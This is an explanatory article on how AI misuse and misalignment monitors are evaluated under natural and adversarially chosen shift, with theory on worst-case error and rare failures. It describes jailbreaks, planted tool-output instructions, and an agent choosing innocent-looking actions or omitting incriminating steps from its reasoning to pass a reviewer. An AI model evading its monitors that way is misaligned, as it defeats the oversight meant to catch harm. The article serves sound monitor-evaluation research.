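# Natural and adversarially chosen distribution shift in the evaluation of AI monitors

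## What monitors do and how their test inputs are chosen

An AI monitor is a classifier that checks an AI system in use and flags or blocks what it classifies as harmful. Some monitors read users' requests and the system's replies. Others read the actions of an AI agent (a language model that uses tools and works through tasks on its own), or the numbers a model computes internally as it runs. Developers rely on monitors partly because training a model to refuse harmful requests has not proved robust enough. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) gives this reason for the monitors Google DeepMind built against cyber misuse of its Gemini models. Monitors are also used to detect problems that start with the AI system itself. The *Technical primer* (2026) from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) lists mistakes, unauthorised actions and unsanctioned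 strategies.

A monitor in use receives inputs that differ from its training data. The difference is often unintended, and test scores often come from data that differs in this way. But the people and systems that a monitor is meant to catch can deliberately choose how their inputs differ, and a developer who relies on a test score needs to know how much lower it would be when they do.

### Types of monitor

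A guard model is a language model trained to label conversations safe or unsafe. Llama Guard and ShieldGemma are widely used examples. In *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs*, Feng, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) built theirs by taking a pretrained language model, adding a final layer that outputs the probability that a conversation is unsafe, and training the result on about 85,000 labelled conversations.

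A prompted language model does the same job without special training. The operator sends a general-purpose model a detection instruction along with the request, and reads the verdict from the reply. Anthropic uses a variant in which its model Claude assesses each of its own conversations just after responding. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) explains that this takes little extra computation, because the model has already processed the conversation and only has to read a short instruction and write a few words.

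An activation probe is a much smaller classifier trained on a language model's activations, the long list of numbers the model computes for each token (a word or piece of a word) as it processes text. The model computes these numbers anyway, so the only extra computation is the probe's own. *Beyond Linear Probes* (2025) compared a linear probe of 5,377 parameters with a version of Llama Guard that has about 8 billion, roughly one and a half million times as many.

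Many operators combine a low-compute monitor with a high-compute one in a cascade. *Calibrate-Then-Delegate* (2026) describes three parts: a low-compute model such as a probe, a more capable expert that uses more compute, and a delegation rule that determines which inputs go to the expert. Cascades can have more than two levels. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes an internal system with five, in this order: activation probes, a model-based reviewer, an investigative agent, an automated investigation and people.

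### One request and its threshold

Suppose a student asks Gemini how the 2017 breach of the credit agency Equifax exploited a known software flaw. Kramár and colleagues use a request like this as an example of a "hard negative", a harmless question that looks like an attack. The text splits into n tokens, and at a layer in the middle of the model each token j has a list of activations x_j. A linear probe holds one learned weight for each number in the list. It multiplies activations by weights, adds up the products for each token, averages over the tokens and squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1:

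score = σ( (w·x₁ + w·x₂ + … + w·xₙ) / n + b )

Here w is the list of weights, b is a learned constant and σ is the squeezing function. If the score exceeds a threshold τ, which the operator has fixed in advance, the system applies a safeguard, such as blocking the reply or sending the conversation for review. Otherwise the model answers as usual.

Suppose the student's question scores 0.62. The monitor lets it through if τ is 0.7 but wrongly flags it if τ is 0.5. A cascade has two thresholds, for example 0.3 and 0.9. The probe alone clears inputs that score 0.3 or lower and flags those that score 0.9 or higher. A language model reads the inputs in between, including the student's question, and decides whether to flag them.

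### Measuring the errors

A monitor can fail in two ways. The miss rate, or false negative rate, is the share of harmful cases it fails to flag. The false positive rate is the share of harmless cases it flags. Recall is the share of harmful cases it flags, so recall and miss rate add up to 100%. The invented counts below are for one monitor tested on 100 harmful and 10,000 harmless requests at three thresholds.

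| Threshold | Harmful requests flagged | Harmful requests missed | Harmless requests flagged | Miss rate | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 55 | 45 | 10 | 45% | 0.1% |
| 0.7 | 75 | 25 | 100 | 25% | 1% |
| 0.5 | 90 | 10 | 600 | 10% | 6% |

Lowering the threshold from 0.9 to 0.5 catches 35 more harmful requests but produces 590 more false alarms. Every row describes the same monitor, so a miss rate means little without the corresponding false positive rate. Researchers therefore often report recall at a fixed false positive rate. Here, recall is 75% at a 1% false positive rate. To calculate this measure, Feng and colleagues set the threshold so that exactly 1% of harmless conversations of the same kind as the training data exceed it, then count the share of harmful test conversations that exceed it.

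Even a 1% false alarm rate can produce many false alarms for each catch when harmful requests are rare. If one request in 10,000 is harmful, a million requests contain 100 harmful ones. At the middle threshold, the monitor catches 75 of these and raises about 10,000 false alarms, or about 133 per catch. Kramár and colleagues account for this when choosing a threshold by minimising a weighted average of error rates, with weights of 50 for false alarms on ordinary traffic, 5 for misses and 2 for false alarms on hard negatives.

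AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) does not depend on a threshold. It is the probability that a random harmful case scores higher than a random harmless one, with ties counting half, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. If the invented monitor gave only four distinct scores, one for each band set by the three thresholds, its AUROC would be 0.94. The same monitor misses a quarter of the harmful requests at one of those thresholds.

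The gap can be far wider. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (Gao, 2026) tested a probe for predicting whether an AI agent would carry out an instruction planted in a tool's output. The probe had an AUROC of 0.92, but at a threshold set in advance for a 5% false-alarm budget, it detected none of the 38 cases in which the agent carried out the instruction at least once in ten attempts. The sample is small, just under the minimum of 40 that Gao had set beforehand, but it still shows that a high AUROC does not guarantee any detections at the threshold an operator would use.

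A monitor's measured detection rate also depends on how the harmful cases were identified. Zhang and colleagues report that Claude's self-assessment flags 78% of potentially harmful conversations at a 1% false positive rate. They count a conversation as potentially harmful if a stronger prompted classifier flags it, so a harmful conversation that both methods miss does not lower the 78%.

### Natural shift and chosen shift

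All these figures depend on both the monitor and the test data. Distribution shift means that the mix of inputs and correct labels in testing or use differs from the mix in training. The shift is natural if nobody chose it to make the classifier fail. *LaF* (2022) attributes natural shift to changes of environment or population, such as new customers. For a monitor, the change could be a new product, another language or longer documents. Kramár and colleagues found the move from short to very long inputs especially difficult for existing probes. The monitored model can also change. A probe depends on how one version of the model represents things internally, so *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (2026) examines whether a frozen probe stays valid after a routine update.

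Adversarially chosen shift, or chosen shift, is a difference that an opponent selects because the classifier fails on it. It mostly affects the miss rate, because someone who wants to get past a monitor has no reason to alter what harmless users send. Harmless users' requests still drift by accident, which can move the false alarm rate away from its target. In Gao's experiment, thresholds meant to allow 10% false alarms produced 18.7% to 20% on the test data.

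Researchers often draw the line differently, according to how an input was made. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, use "natural" for test sets of unmodified photographs and "synthetic" for altered ones. Their natural group includes ImageNet-A, whose makers collected ordinary photographs from the web and kept only those that a particular classifier got wrong, and a video test that scores each classifier on its worst frame from a run of near-identical ones. Both tests use unaltered pictures selected for the errors they cause. The synthetic group includes random noise and simulated snow as well as alterations computed to defeat the classifier under test.

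Test inputs differ in whether they were altered and in whether they were selected by chance or by an opponent. All four combinations occur with monitors. A harmful request in somebody's ordinary words is unaltered and selected by chance. A plainly worded request that an attacker keeps using after noticing that it gets through is also unaltered, but the attacker has selected it. Feng and colleagues machine-translated harmless conversations into Swahili, which altered them without any search for failures. A jailbreak, an input crafted to get around a model's restrictions, is both altered and selected by an opponent.

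Standard definitions of an adversarial example differ. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US standards agency NIST, defines it as a modified test sample that makes a model misbehave. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) defines it as an input supplied by an adversary, whatever it looks like. The second definition suits monitors better, because a harmful request can get past a monitor without looking strange.

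### Attacks that respond to the monitor and attacks that do not

A test set full of attacks may still contain no chosen shift in this sense. A fixed attack set is a stored collection, usually made against other systems, that is not adapted to the monitor being tested. Kramár and colleagues include one, made by applying a list of known jailbreaks to their harmful test requests. Gilmer and colleagues explain that such a set is much easier to defend against, because any procedure that ignores the defender's model produces one particular distribution of inputs, which the defender can sample and train on. An adaptive attack is developed with knowledge of the defence under test, or with feedback from it. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, call success against non-adaptive attacks "necessary but not sufficient" and consider such a test of very limited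 use on its own.

A test set's name does not reliably show how its inputs were chosen. Kramár and colleagues call one of their test sets "adaptive red teaming". Red teaming is a test in which people or programs try to make a safeguard fail. In the final version of the set, a language model rewrites each harmful request once, without feedback on whether the rewrite worked. The team had tried a version with repeated feedback and found it not significantly better. They also used an automated search to tune the rewriting instruction, so the set lies somewhere between a fixed attack set and an adaptive attack.

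The difficulty of an adaptive attack depends on the threat model, which states what the opponent knows, what they may change and what resources they have. Carlini and colleagues advise assuming that the opponent knows how the defence works, except for small, replaceable secrets such as a cryptographic key. Gilmer and colleagues add the opponent's starting point and the order of moves. For example, somebody who wants help with a cyberattack can word the request in any way that still gets a useful answer, and normally moves after the developer has finalised the monitor. The number of attempts also matters. If a monitor misses 5% of attempts, independently each time, even an unskilled attacker has a 40% chance of getting at least one of ten attempts through.

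Worst-case error is the highest error rate over all the input distributions an opponent can produce, so it has no definite value until someone specifies the threat model. AISI's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* encourages developers to state their assumptions and the threat actors they have in mind, and it lists red-teaming and tests on existing datasets as separate types of evidence.

### Who does the choosing

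The familiar opponent is an outside attacker, either a user who wants forbidden help or a third party who plants instructions where an AI agent will read them. These attackers can try repeatedly, share what they learn with others, and stop once an attempt succeeds.

The monitored agent can also choose the inputs its monitor sees. According to AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), developers typically use one frontier agent to review another's actions and the reasoning text in which it plans them. An agent pursuing its own aim could favour actions that look innocent to the reviewer, or leave incriminating steps out of its written reasoning. Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor through its written reasoning under some adversarial conditions. In a simulation of more than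 54,000 internal coding tasks, it also drew about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as its predecessor. OpenAI presents the drop as better behaviour, which it may well be, but flags would also drop if the monitor missed more misbehaviour.

Finally, a training process can unintentionally select for a monitor's errors. If developers reward a model for output that the monitor passes, training strengthens good behaviour and also any bad behaviour that the monitor misses. Kramár and colleagues ran into a small case of this in their automated search for stronger test attacks. The scoring rule treated a missing response as a success, and the search began to produce inputs that crashed the server. Gilmer and colleagues connect adversarial examples in general to Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being useful once it becomes a target. Such selection pressure counts as an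 opponent here, even when it is unintended.

### Three questions about a natural-shift score

Suppose monitor A misses 10% of harmful cases on a naturally shifted test set and monitor B misses 20%. What can a developer who expects an opponent conclude from these numbers?

A monitor's miss rate under natural shift does not necessarily limit its worst-case miss rate. A monitor that misses 10% of cases under natural shift might still miss, say, 90% against a determined attacker. Random testing is a poor way to find rare failures. Carlini and colleagues calculate that a million random tests have just under a 0.1% chance of exposing a fault that occurs once in a billion inputs. An attacker can search for that fault deliberately instead of waiting for it to occur by chance.

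A score that sets no limit could still be useful for choosing between products if it ranks monitors in the right order. If a natural-shift test ranks A above B, and opponents then push A to 60% and B to 80%, the test's ranking was right even though both of its numbers were far too low. The ranking was wrong if they push A to 90% and B to 50%.

The remaining question is whether raising a monitor's natural-shift score also improves its performance against an opponent. A correct ranking of monitors would not settle this, because larger models, for instance, might do better on both kinds of test for reasons unrelated to the change a developer has in mind. Direct evidence comes from altering one monitor, for example by training it on more varied data, and letting opponents adapt to it both before and after the change.

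## What theory says about averages and worst cases

The miss rate and the worst-case error can both be defined from a monitor's error set E, which contains every harmful input that the monitor fails to flag at its chosen threshold. If harmful inputs arrive according to a distribution Q, the miss rate is the expected value of a variable that equals 1 for a miss and 0 for a catch. That is the same as the probability of landing in E:

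miss rate under Q = P(x is in E), with x drawn from Q

If U is the set of distributions that the threat model allows, the worst-case error is a supremum, the smallest number that no miss rate in the set exceeds:

worst-case error = sup of the miss rate under Q, over all Q in U

If the test distribution belongs to U, the miss rate on the test is a lower bound on the worst-case error. Without further assumptions, nothing else follows. If the opponent cannot produce the test distribution, the lower bound does not follow either. For example, a 30% miss rate on book-length documents gives no bound on the worst-case error for an opponent who can only send short messages.

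An opponent with no restrictions could put all the probability on a single input. The worst-case error would then be 100% if E contained any input the opponent could send, and 0% otherwise. Nearly every real monitor would score 100%, so the score would not help compare them. Theorists therefore restrict U by limiting either how far the opponent can move each input or how much the opponent can raise its probability.

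### Moving each input within a budget

Most research on adversarial examples limits the distance. The opponent receives an input x from the natural distribution P and may replace it with any input within a distance ε, the budget. This looks different from distribution shift, because the opponent alters inputs one at a time. Pydi and Jog (2022), in *The Many Faces of Adversarial Risk*, prove that the two descriptions give the same number, under mild technical conditions:

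average over x from P of (worst loss within ε of x) = worst, over all P′ within ε of P, of (average loss under P′)

The distance between distributions on the right-hand side is the ∞-Wasserstein distance. If P and P′ are two heaps of sand, they are within ε of each other when someone can reshape one into the other without moving any grain further than ε.

Suppose a test has four equally common harmful inputs. The monitor misses one and catches three, but two of the three it catches are within distance ε of an error. Counting input by input, the opponent can get three of the four through, so the adversarial error is 75%. In terms of distributions, the opponent moves the two caught inputs that are near an error into E and leaves the others alone, which puts three quarters of the new distribution's weight in E. The answers agree because the opponent can choose the best move for each input separately,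 and together these moves produce the worst distribution.

Other Wasserstein distances limit the average movement instead of the maximum, so the opponent can move a few inputs far if the rest stay unchanged. *Adversarial Risk Bounds via Function Transformation* (Khim and Loh, 2018) shows that the worst case under these looser limits is an upper bound on the adversarial error and may exceed it.

Distributionally robust optimisation is the study of models that must perform well on the worst distribution in a stated set, and it includes attacks on individual inputs. *Wasserstein distributional adversarial training for deep neural networks* (2025) describes ordinary adversarial training, in which developers train a model on perturbed inputs that raise its loss, as a special case of distributionally robust optimisation. It credits this observation to Staib and Jegelka.

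Adversarial error can be used to bound error under natural shift. *Risk Analysis and Design Against Adversarial Actions* (2025) proves that if a shift moves inputs by at most μ on average, the error after the shift is at most μ/R plus the error when an adversary can move each input by up to R. This is because at most a share μ/R of the inputs can move further than R, and the adversarial error already covers the rest. If the adversarial error is 5% and R is ten times the average movement, the error under natural shift is at most 15%. No such formula bounds adversarial error using a good natural-shift score.

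For text monitors, choosing the distance is difficult. Two versions of a harmful request may have no words in common, while adding the word "not" can reverse a sentence's meaning. The equality still holds if every rewording that gets the attacker a useful answer counts as within budget, but the set of reachable distributions is then enormous.

### When an average does set a limit

An average is more informative about an opponent who can only change how common inputs are. Suppose the opponent can raise no input's probability by more than a factor M, so that for every set A of inputs

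P′(A) ≤ M × P(A)

This bound applies to the error set E, so the error under P′ is at most M times the average error. If the average error is 1%, the worst case is at most 10% at M = 10 and 50% at M = 50. At M = 100 the bound is 100%, which rules nothing out. No tighter bound is possible from the average alone, because an opponent who shifts as much probability onto E as M allows reaches it exactly.

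In online learning, a model learns from a stream of inputs that an adversary may choose. Researchers in this field call an adversary "smooth" if it meets this condition. *Oracle-Efficient Online Learning for Beyond Worst-Case Adversaries* (2022) writes the condition with σ in place of 1/M and uses the uniform distribution as the base. *Smoothed Online Learning is as Easy as Statistical Learning* (2022) allows any base distribution that the learner can sample from.

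The same condition describes minorities within a population. In *Evaluating Model Performance Under Worst-case Subpopulations*, Li, Namkoong and Xia (2024) study how badly a model can perform on any subpopulation that makes up at least a share α of the data. Restricting the data to such a group raises its members' probability by a factor of at most 1/α, so α = 10% corresponds to M = 10. The worst case then equals the average loss over the share α of the data on which the model performs worst, which financial risk managers call conditional value at risk. Li and colleagues also look for the smallest α at which the worst case remains acceptable. If a monitor misses 1% of harmful traffic on average and the tolerance is 20%, its miss rate is acceptable for every group that makes up at least 5% of that traffic.

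The evaluator can choose which attributes define a group, and this can tighten the limit on the miss rate considerably. Suppose Swahili makes up 2% of harmful test requests and an opponent can choose the language of a request but nothing else about it. Writing only in Swahili makes Swahili requests 50 times as common (M = 50), so an average miss rate of 1% allows for a rate of up to 50%. But if the evaluator measures each language separately and finds that the highest miss rate is 6%, in Swahili, then 6% is the worst case for this opponent.

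Some opponents do satisfy the condition. Someone who drafts ten requests as ordinary users would and sends the most promising one has M = 10. This is because the chosen request can lie in a set only if at least one of the ten drafts does. An AI agent that picks at random from the top-scoring tenth of a fixed distribution of actions, a design called a quantilizer, also has M = 10.

But when an attacker can write freely, no useful M satisfies this condition. A particular fifty-word request may have a natural probability far below one in a trillion, and the attacker can send it every time. An attacker may also write something with zero natural probability, which reweighting could not produce. *Adversarial Classification via Distributional Robustness with Wasserstein Ambiguity* (2020) likewise finds close links between adversarial training and sets based on movement, but no strong theoretical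 connection for a common family of sets based on reweighting.

### Rare failures and repeated tries

Suppose a group of similar inputs, all of which the monitor misses, has a natural probability of one in a million. A benchmark of 10,000 random items contains 0.01 of them on average, and the chance that it contains at least one is

1 − (1 − 0.000001)^10,000 ≈ 1%

So 99 out of 100 such benchmarks would not reveal the failure. An opponent who finds it can use it every time, which makes the failure a million times more likely.

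A larger benchmark gives only limited help. If a monitor catches all 10,000 random harmful cases, a developer can be 95% confident that its true miss rate on that distribution is below about 0.03%, because a monitor with a higher rate would miss at least one case in more than 95% of such tests. If an opponent can make some inputs up to M times more common, the upper bound on the miss rate rises to M times 0.03%, which is below 100% only while M is below about 3,300. A perfect score on 10,000 items therefore puts no limit on the miss rate against an opponent who can make some inputs 5,000 times more common.

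Repeated tries are enough to find a more common failure, while finding a rare one takes skill or luck. If each try independently gets through with probability p, the chance that at least one of n tries gets through is 1 − (1 − p)^n.

| Miss rate per try | Tries for a 50% chance of success | Tries for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 14 | 59 |
| 1% | 69 | 299 |
| 0.1% | 693 | 2,995 |

If a monitor catches 99% of independent attempts, an attacker has an even chance of getting past it at least once in 69 tries. Cutting the miss rate tenfold means the attacker needs about ten times as many tries for the same chance, which may take a person a week but an automated program very little time.

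Independence between tries is a strong assumption, and if it fails, an attacker may need more or fewer tries than the table suggests. If the 1% average comes from a monitor that always misses one topic in a hundred and never misses the others, an attacker who cares about a single topic either succeeds at once or never does. An attacker who learns from each refusal needs fewer tries than the table suggests. The operator can also limit n. At a 1% miss rate, nearly every failed try produces a flag, so if the operator closes an account at its fifth flag, the attacker has only a 4.9% chance of succeeding with that account. This protection is weaker if the attacker can open new accounts freely.

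### Forecasting rare failures from random samples

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) uses extrapolation to estimate failures too rare to appear in any practical test. The paper studies harmful outputs from language models, but the same mathematics would apply to a monitor's misses if the monitor gave each input a graded score for how close it came to being missed.

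Jones and colleagues start from the fact that a language model's answers vary. A query that produces a harmless answer today may produce a harmful one on the thousandth attempt. They call the chance that a single answer shows the unwanted behaviour the query's "elicitation probability". A test that records only whether one answer was harmful discards this information, whereas elicitation probabilities show how close each query came. The overall chance of at least one harmful answer from n queries with probabilities p₁ to pₙ is

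1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ)

This is the repeated-tries formula, except that the probability can differ from one try to the next. If each of a million queries has a one-in-a-million chance of producing a harmful answer, the chance of getting at least one harmful answer is 63%.

The few queries with the highest probabilities often account for much of the risk, so the method forecasts how the highest probability grows with the number of queries. It converts each probability p into a score, −log(−log p). Extreme value theory, the statistics of maxima, gives reason to expect the highest scores to rise linearly with the logarithm of the number of queries. Jones and colleagues fit a line to the ten highest scores in the test and extend it.

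Suppose, as an invented example, that the highest probability is typically 10⁻⁶ among 100 queries and 10⁻⁴ among 1,000. The exponent has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4, and on a straight line it shrinks by a third again with every further tenfold increase. The forecast is then about 0.2% for 10,000 queries, 1.7% for 100,000 and 6.5% for a million. A developer who had seen only failures with probabilities of 10⁻⁴ or less would therefore have reason to expect that, among a million queries, one would work about one time in fifteen.

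To test the forecasts on misuse, Jones and colleagues had a language model write 100,000 queries about each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological topics. They then used small samples to predict the highest elicitation probability in much larger ones. They mostly measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence because this requires less computation. When they used 900 queries to predict the result for 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all the sample sizes they tried, 72% of the forecasts were that close. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, while those from a simpler method that fitted a curve to the whole sample instead of its extreme end were too low 72% of the time.

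All of this assumes that the test queries and the later queries come from the same distribution. Jones and colleagues state this assumption, describe their simulated attackers as non-adaptive and note that real adversaries may adjust their queries to the model. A forecast for n queries describes the best of n random draws, which is what an opponent with M = n could achieve. An attacker who studies each refusal and changes approach is no longer drawing from the test distribution. This skill might help as much as a thousand extra draws or a billion, and the test data cannot be used to tell which. If the attacker adopts a style of request that the test distribution almost never produces, the ten highest scores may not reflect it.

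Newer methods estimate how often rare failures occur using fewer samples. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) creates an unsafe version of a model, in which harmful answers are common, and corrects mathematically for the difference between the two versions. With 500 samples, this method can estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000 for a given query, while the same number of direct samples would usually contain no harmful answers.

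In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) specify a distribution over prompts, then work towards its extremes in stages and multiply the probabilities of the stages together. They tested 12 models for excessively long answers and ten of those for repetitive answers as well. The estimates varied substantially with both the prompt distribution and the model, and they warn against reading them as rates in actual use. They also point out that automated red-teaming finds severe failures by moving towards prompts that cause them, but no longer shows how probable those failures were under the original distribution. Better sampling reduces the uncertainty about one distribution, but an opponent can still choose a different one.

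### The case that noise errors and adversarial errors are one phenomenon

In *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019) argue that average error and the worst case are much more closely connected than the discussion so far suggests. In their view, an image classifier's mistakes on randomly corrupted images and on adversarial ones have the same cause. If so, a test with random noise can show roughly how much an attacker must change an image to cause a mistake.

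Their argument begins with a linear classifier, which divides the space of images with a flat boundary. Around a correctly classified image, the error set is then a half-space, everything on the far side of the boundary. Now add random Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to each of the image's n pixel values. Only the part of the noise that points straight at the boundary can carry the image across, and that part has standard deviation σ however many pixels there are. The error rate in noise, μ, therefore determines the distance d from the clean image to the nearest error:

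d = −σ Φ⁻¹(μ)

Here Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. For a 1% error rate it gives −2.33, so at σ = 0.1 the nearest error is at distance 0.23. The noise has a typical length of σ√n, where n is the number of pixel values, because it has a component in every direction and not only towards the nearest error. The small colour photographs in the CIFAR-10 dataset have 3,072 pixel values, so the typical length is 5.54, about 24 times the distance to the nearest error. With only three pixel values, the typical length would be 0.17, which is less than the distance to the nearest error.

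Neural networks do not have flat boundaries, so Ford and colleagues tested the formula on several networks, using the CIFAR-10 and ImageNet datasets. For each test picture, they found the noise level that caused errors 1% of the time, then used an attack algorithm to search for the nearest error, or adversarial example. For most pictures, the distance to the nearest one they found was close to what the formula predicts from that noise level.

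The Gaussian isoperimetric inequality holds for an error set of any shape. If noisy versions of an image land in the error set with probability μ, and μ is below one half, then the median distance from a noisy version to the nearest error is at most −σ Φ⁻¹(μ). A half-space reaches this limit exactly, so no other shape keeps errors further away for the same error rate. The five models tested were already close to the limit, so increasing the distance would mainly require reducing their error rate in noise. The theorem covers only distances from noisy images, and the evidence linking error rate in noise to distance from clean images comes from the experiments.

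As further evidence, adversarial training reduced errors on noisy pictures, and training on noisy pictures moderately improved resistance to adversarial changes. Other researchers have measured this relationship across large collections of classifiers. Several published defences that later failed against attack had also brought no improvement on noisy pictures, so Ford and colleagues recommend testing any new defence on noisy pictures as a simple check.

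The connection has exceptions even for images. At the most severe loss of contrast, an ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier was 85.7% accurate and an adversarially trained one was 55.3% accurate. An adversarially trained classifier of handwritten digits resisted small adversarial changes but did worse than an ordinary one in most kinds of noise. When random specks covered the picture, its accuracy was 27.5%, compared with 81.4% for the ordinary classifier. Ford and colleagues explain that this classifier violates the assumption that the boundary is nearly flat.

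The same formula also shows how demanding the connection is. These are the distances for a half-space at σ = 0.1:

| Error rate in noise | Distance to the nearest error |
|---|---|
| 1% | 0.23 |
| 0.1% | 0.31 |
| 1 in a million | 0.48 |
| 1 in 10¹⁵ | 0.79 |

Reducing the error rate from 1% to one in a million only about doubles the distance to the nearest error. Ford and colleagues calculate that even with much stronger noise, at σ = 0.6, the error rate would have to be below 10⁻¹⁵ to keep errors more than 5 units away. No benchmark could confirm such a rate by random sampling. Training also fell far short of it. A CIFAR-10 network trained on noise at σ = 0.15 reached 99.9% accuracy on its noisy training pictures but 77.5% on new ones. A noise test can therefore expose a weak classifier, but a score that is good by ordinary standards still implies that there are errors nearby.

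### From images to text

Most monitors read text, and the argument needs a different basis for text. Text consists of tokens from a fixed vocabulary, so a word can't be changed by adding a small number to it. *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment* (2026) makes this point about Gaussian noise in methods for proving robustness, and concludes that these methods need to be reformulated for language.

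*The Curse of Concentration in Robust Learning* (2018) proves comparable results for many mathematical spaces, including discrete ones such as strings of zeros and ones, where distance is the number of changed positions. In those spaces, no classifier with a constant error rate, such as 1%, can resist small changes as the strings grow longer. *Can Adversarially Robust Learning Leverage Computational Hardness?* (2018) shows that if a string's n positions are statistically independent, an efficient attack can raise the error from 1% to 99% by changing a number of positions proportional to √n. Words in a sentence are far from independent, so this proof does not cover them.

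Another obstacle is that random changes to text can destroy its meaning. Ford and colleagues assume that noise leaves the correct label unchanged, which is reasonable for a slightly grainy photograph. But replacing random words in a harmful request soon turns it into nonsense that a monitor need not flag. An attacker can carefully paraphrase the request, changing almost every word while keeping its meaning. The error rate under random replacement therefore does not measure the attacker's chances of success. *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models* (2025) derives robustness guarantees from random changes to tokens, and also derives limits on those guarantees when the correct answer depends critically on certain information in the text.

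Activation probes are closer to the image case because they read continuous numbers. For a linear probe that reads a single list of activations, the half-space formula gives the exact distance from the current activations to the boundary. But an outside attacker controls the text, not the activations, and there may be no text that produces the nearest error.

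## Experiments on large collections of image classifiers

Image classification is the field where researchers have tested large numbers of models for both kinds of robustness. Most of these models sort photographs into the 1,000 categories of the ImageNet dataset. The best-known comparisons date from 2020 to 2022, and studies from 2025 and 2026 have revisited parts of them with newer models. Such comparisons can show whether classifiers that do well under natural shift also do well under attack, and whether a change in training that improves one kind of robustness also improves the other.

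### Separating robustness from accuracy

Taori and colleagues tested 204 ImageNet classifiers under 213 conditions, which produced about a billion predictions. The natural conditions included ImageNetV2, a new set of photographs collected by repeating ImageNet's original procedure, and ObjectNet, which shows objects in a variety of scenes. The synthetic conditions included blur, simulated fog and adversarial changes to the pixels.

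Accuracy complicates such comparisons, because a generally better classifier tends to score higher on every test. In an example from the paper, classifier A falls from 80% on ordinary pictures to 75% on shifted ones, and classifier B falls from 90% to 76%. B has the higher score on shifted pictures, but it lost 14 points while A lost only 5. Taori and colleagues therefore define two measures:

effective robustness = accuracy under shift − accuracy under shift expected from ordinary accuracy

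relative robustness = accuracy under shift with an intervention − accuracy under shift without it

The expected accuracy on the shifted test comes from a curve fitted to 78 standard models, whose developers made no special effort to make them robust. Suppose the curve predicts 68% for A, which has 80% ordinary accuracy, and 79% for B, which has 90%. A scores 75% on the shifted test and B scores 76%, so A's effective robustness is +7 points and B's is −3. Relative robustness is the change in shifted accuracy that a modification produces. If A is a modified version of a classifier that scored 88% on the ordinary test and 77% on the shifted one, its relative robustness is −2 points. The modification narrowed the gap between the two tests but lowered both scores. Taori and colleagues count an intervention as useful only if effective and relative robustness are both positive.

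Few interventions met that standard on natural shifts. On ImageNetV2, ordinary accuracy predicted accuracy under shift almost perfectly, and most attempts to make classifiers robust did not raise them above the curve. The main exception was training on far more data, but the gains were small and uneven. One classifier trained this way gained 2.1 points, while another, trained on 300 million pictures, ended up slightly below the curve.

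Taori and colleagues also checked whether classifiers with high effective robustness on synthetic tests had it on ImageNetV2 too. Among models with a robustness intervention or extra training data, the correlation was 0.24 for corrupted pictures and −0.05 for adversarial attacks. Correlation is symmetric, so effective robustness on ImageNetV2 was an equally poor predictor of effective robustness to attack. A developer choosing between two monitors would care about total error rates, but these correlations are weaker evidence about those, because effective robustness excludes whatever ordinary accuracy contributes to both scores.

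### Natural pictures selected for errors

Two of the natural tests use video and score each classifier on its worst frame. Adversarially trained classifiers had an average effective robustness of 6.7 points on one test and 4.9 on the other. Adversarially trained versions of ResNet-50, a widely used network, had an average relative robustness of −8.5 and −0.7 points on the same tests. So replacing an ordinary ResNet-50 with an adversarially trained one would, on average, have increased errors on the worst frames, even though accuracy dropped less than expected from typical frames to worst frames.

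The gain in effective robustness is probably due to how these tests work. For each classifier, they search the close neighbours of each picture for one that the classifier gets wrong. An attack algorithm does the same, but it can also create new neighbours instead of only using recorded images.

The pictures in ImageNet-A, by contrast, were selected only once, against a single ResNet-50. Taori and colleagues found that classifiers with lower ordinary accuracy than ResNet-50 scored close to 0.5% on the set, which is what guessing among its 200 categories would achieve. Above ResNet-50's accuracy, each extra point on ordinary ImageNet pictures came with at least 8 extra points on ImageNet-A, whereas better classifiers closed the gap only slowly on natural tests without such filtering. Scores rose similarly on Swag, a filtered text test of common-sense inference. When Swag was published, the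 best model scored 59% and a human expert 85%. Two months later, the language model BERT scored 86%.

ImageNet-A is therefore close to a worst case for the classifier used to build it, but it is a fixed attack set for later classifiers. An opponent facing a newer classifier would filter again and keep only the images that classifier gets wrong, so even a very good classifier would score about 0% on the new set. The time the search takes is more informative than that score, because errors take longer to find when the classifier makes fewer of them.

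### Why accuracy follows a line under natural shift

In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) extended the work to more than 3,000 trained models, from simple statistical methods to large neural networks. They plotted each model's accuracy on shifted data against its ordinary accuracy, on scales that stretch out the values near 0% and 100%. For many natural shifts, the points fell close to a straight line. The line explained 99.6% of the variation for ImageNetV2, 98.4% for satellite images from later years and 88.1% for wildlife photographs from new camera locations. In such cases, the model with the highest ordinary accuracy is usually also the most accurate under shift.

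Some natural shifts did not follow this pattern. When models classified tissue samples from a hospital absent from their training data, those with 95% ordinary accuracy scored from about 50%, which is chance level, to 95%. The line also fit poorly for random noise on CIFAR-10 pictures, explaining 44% of the variation.

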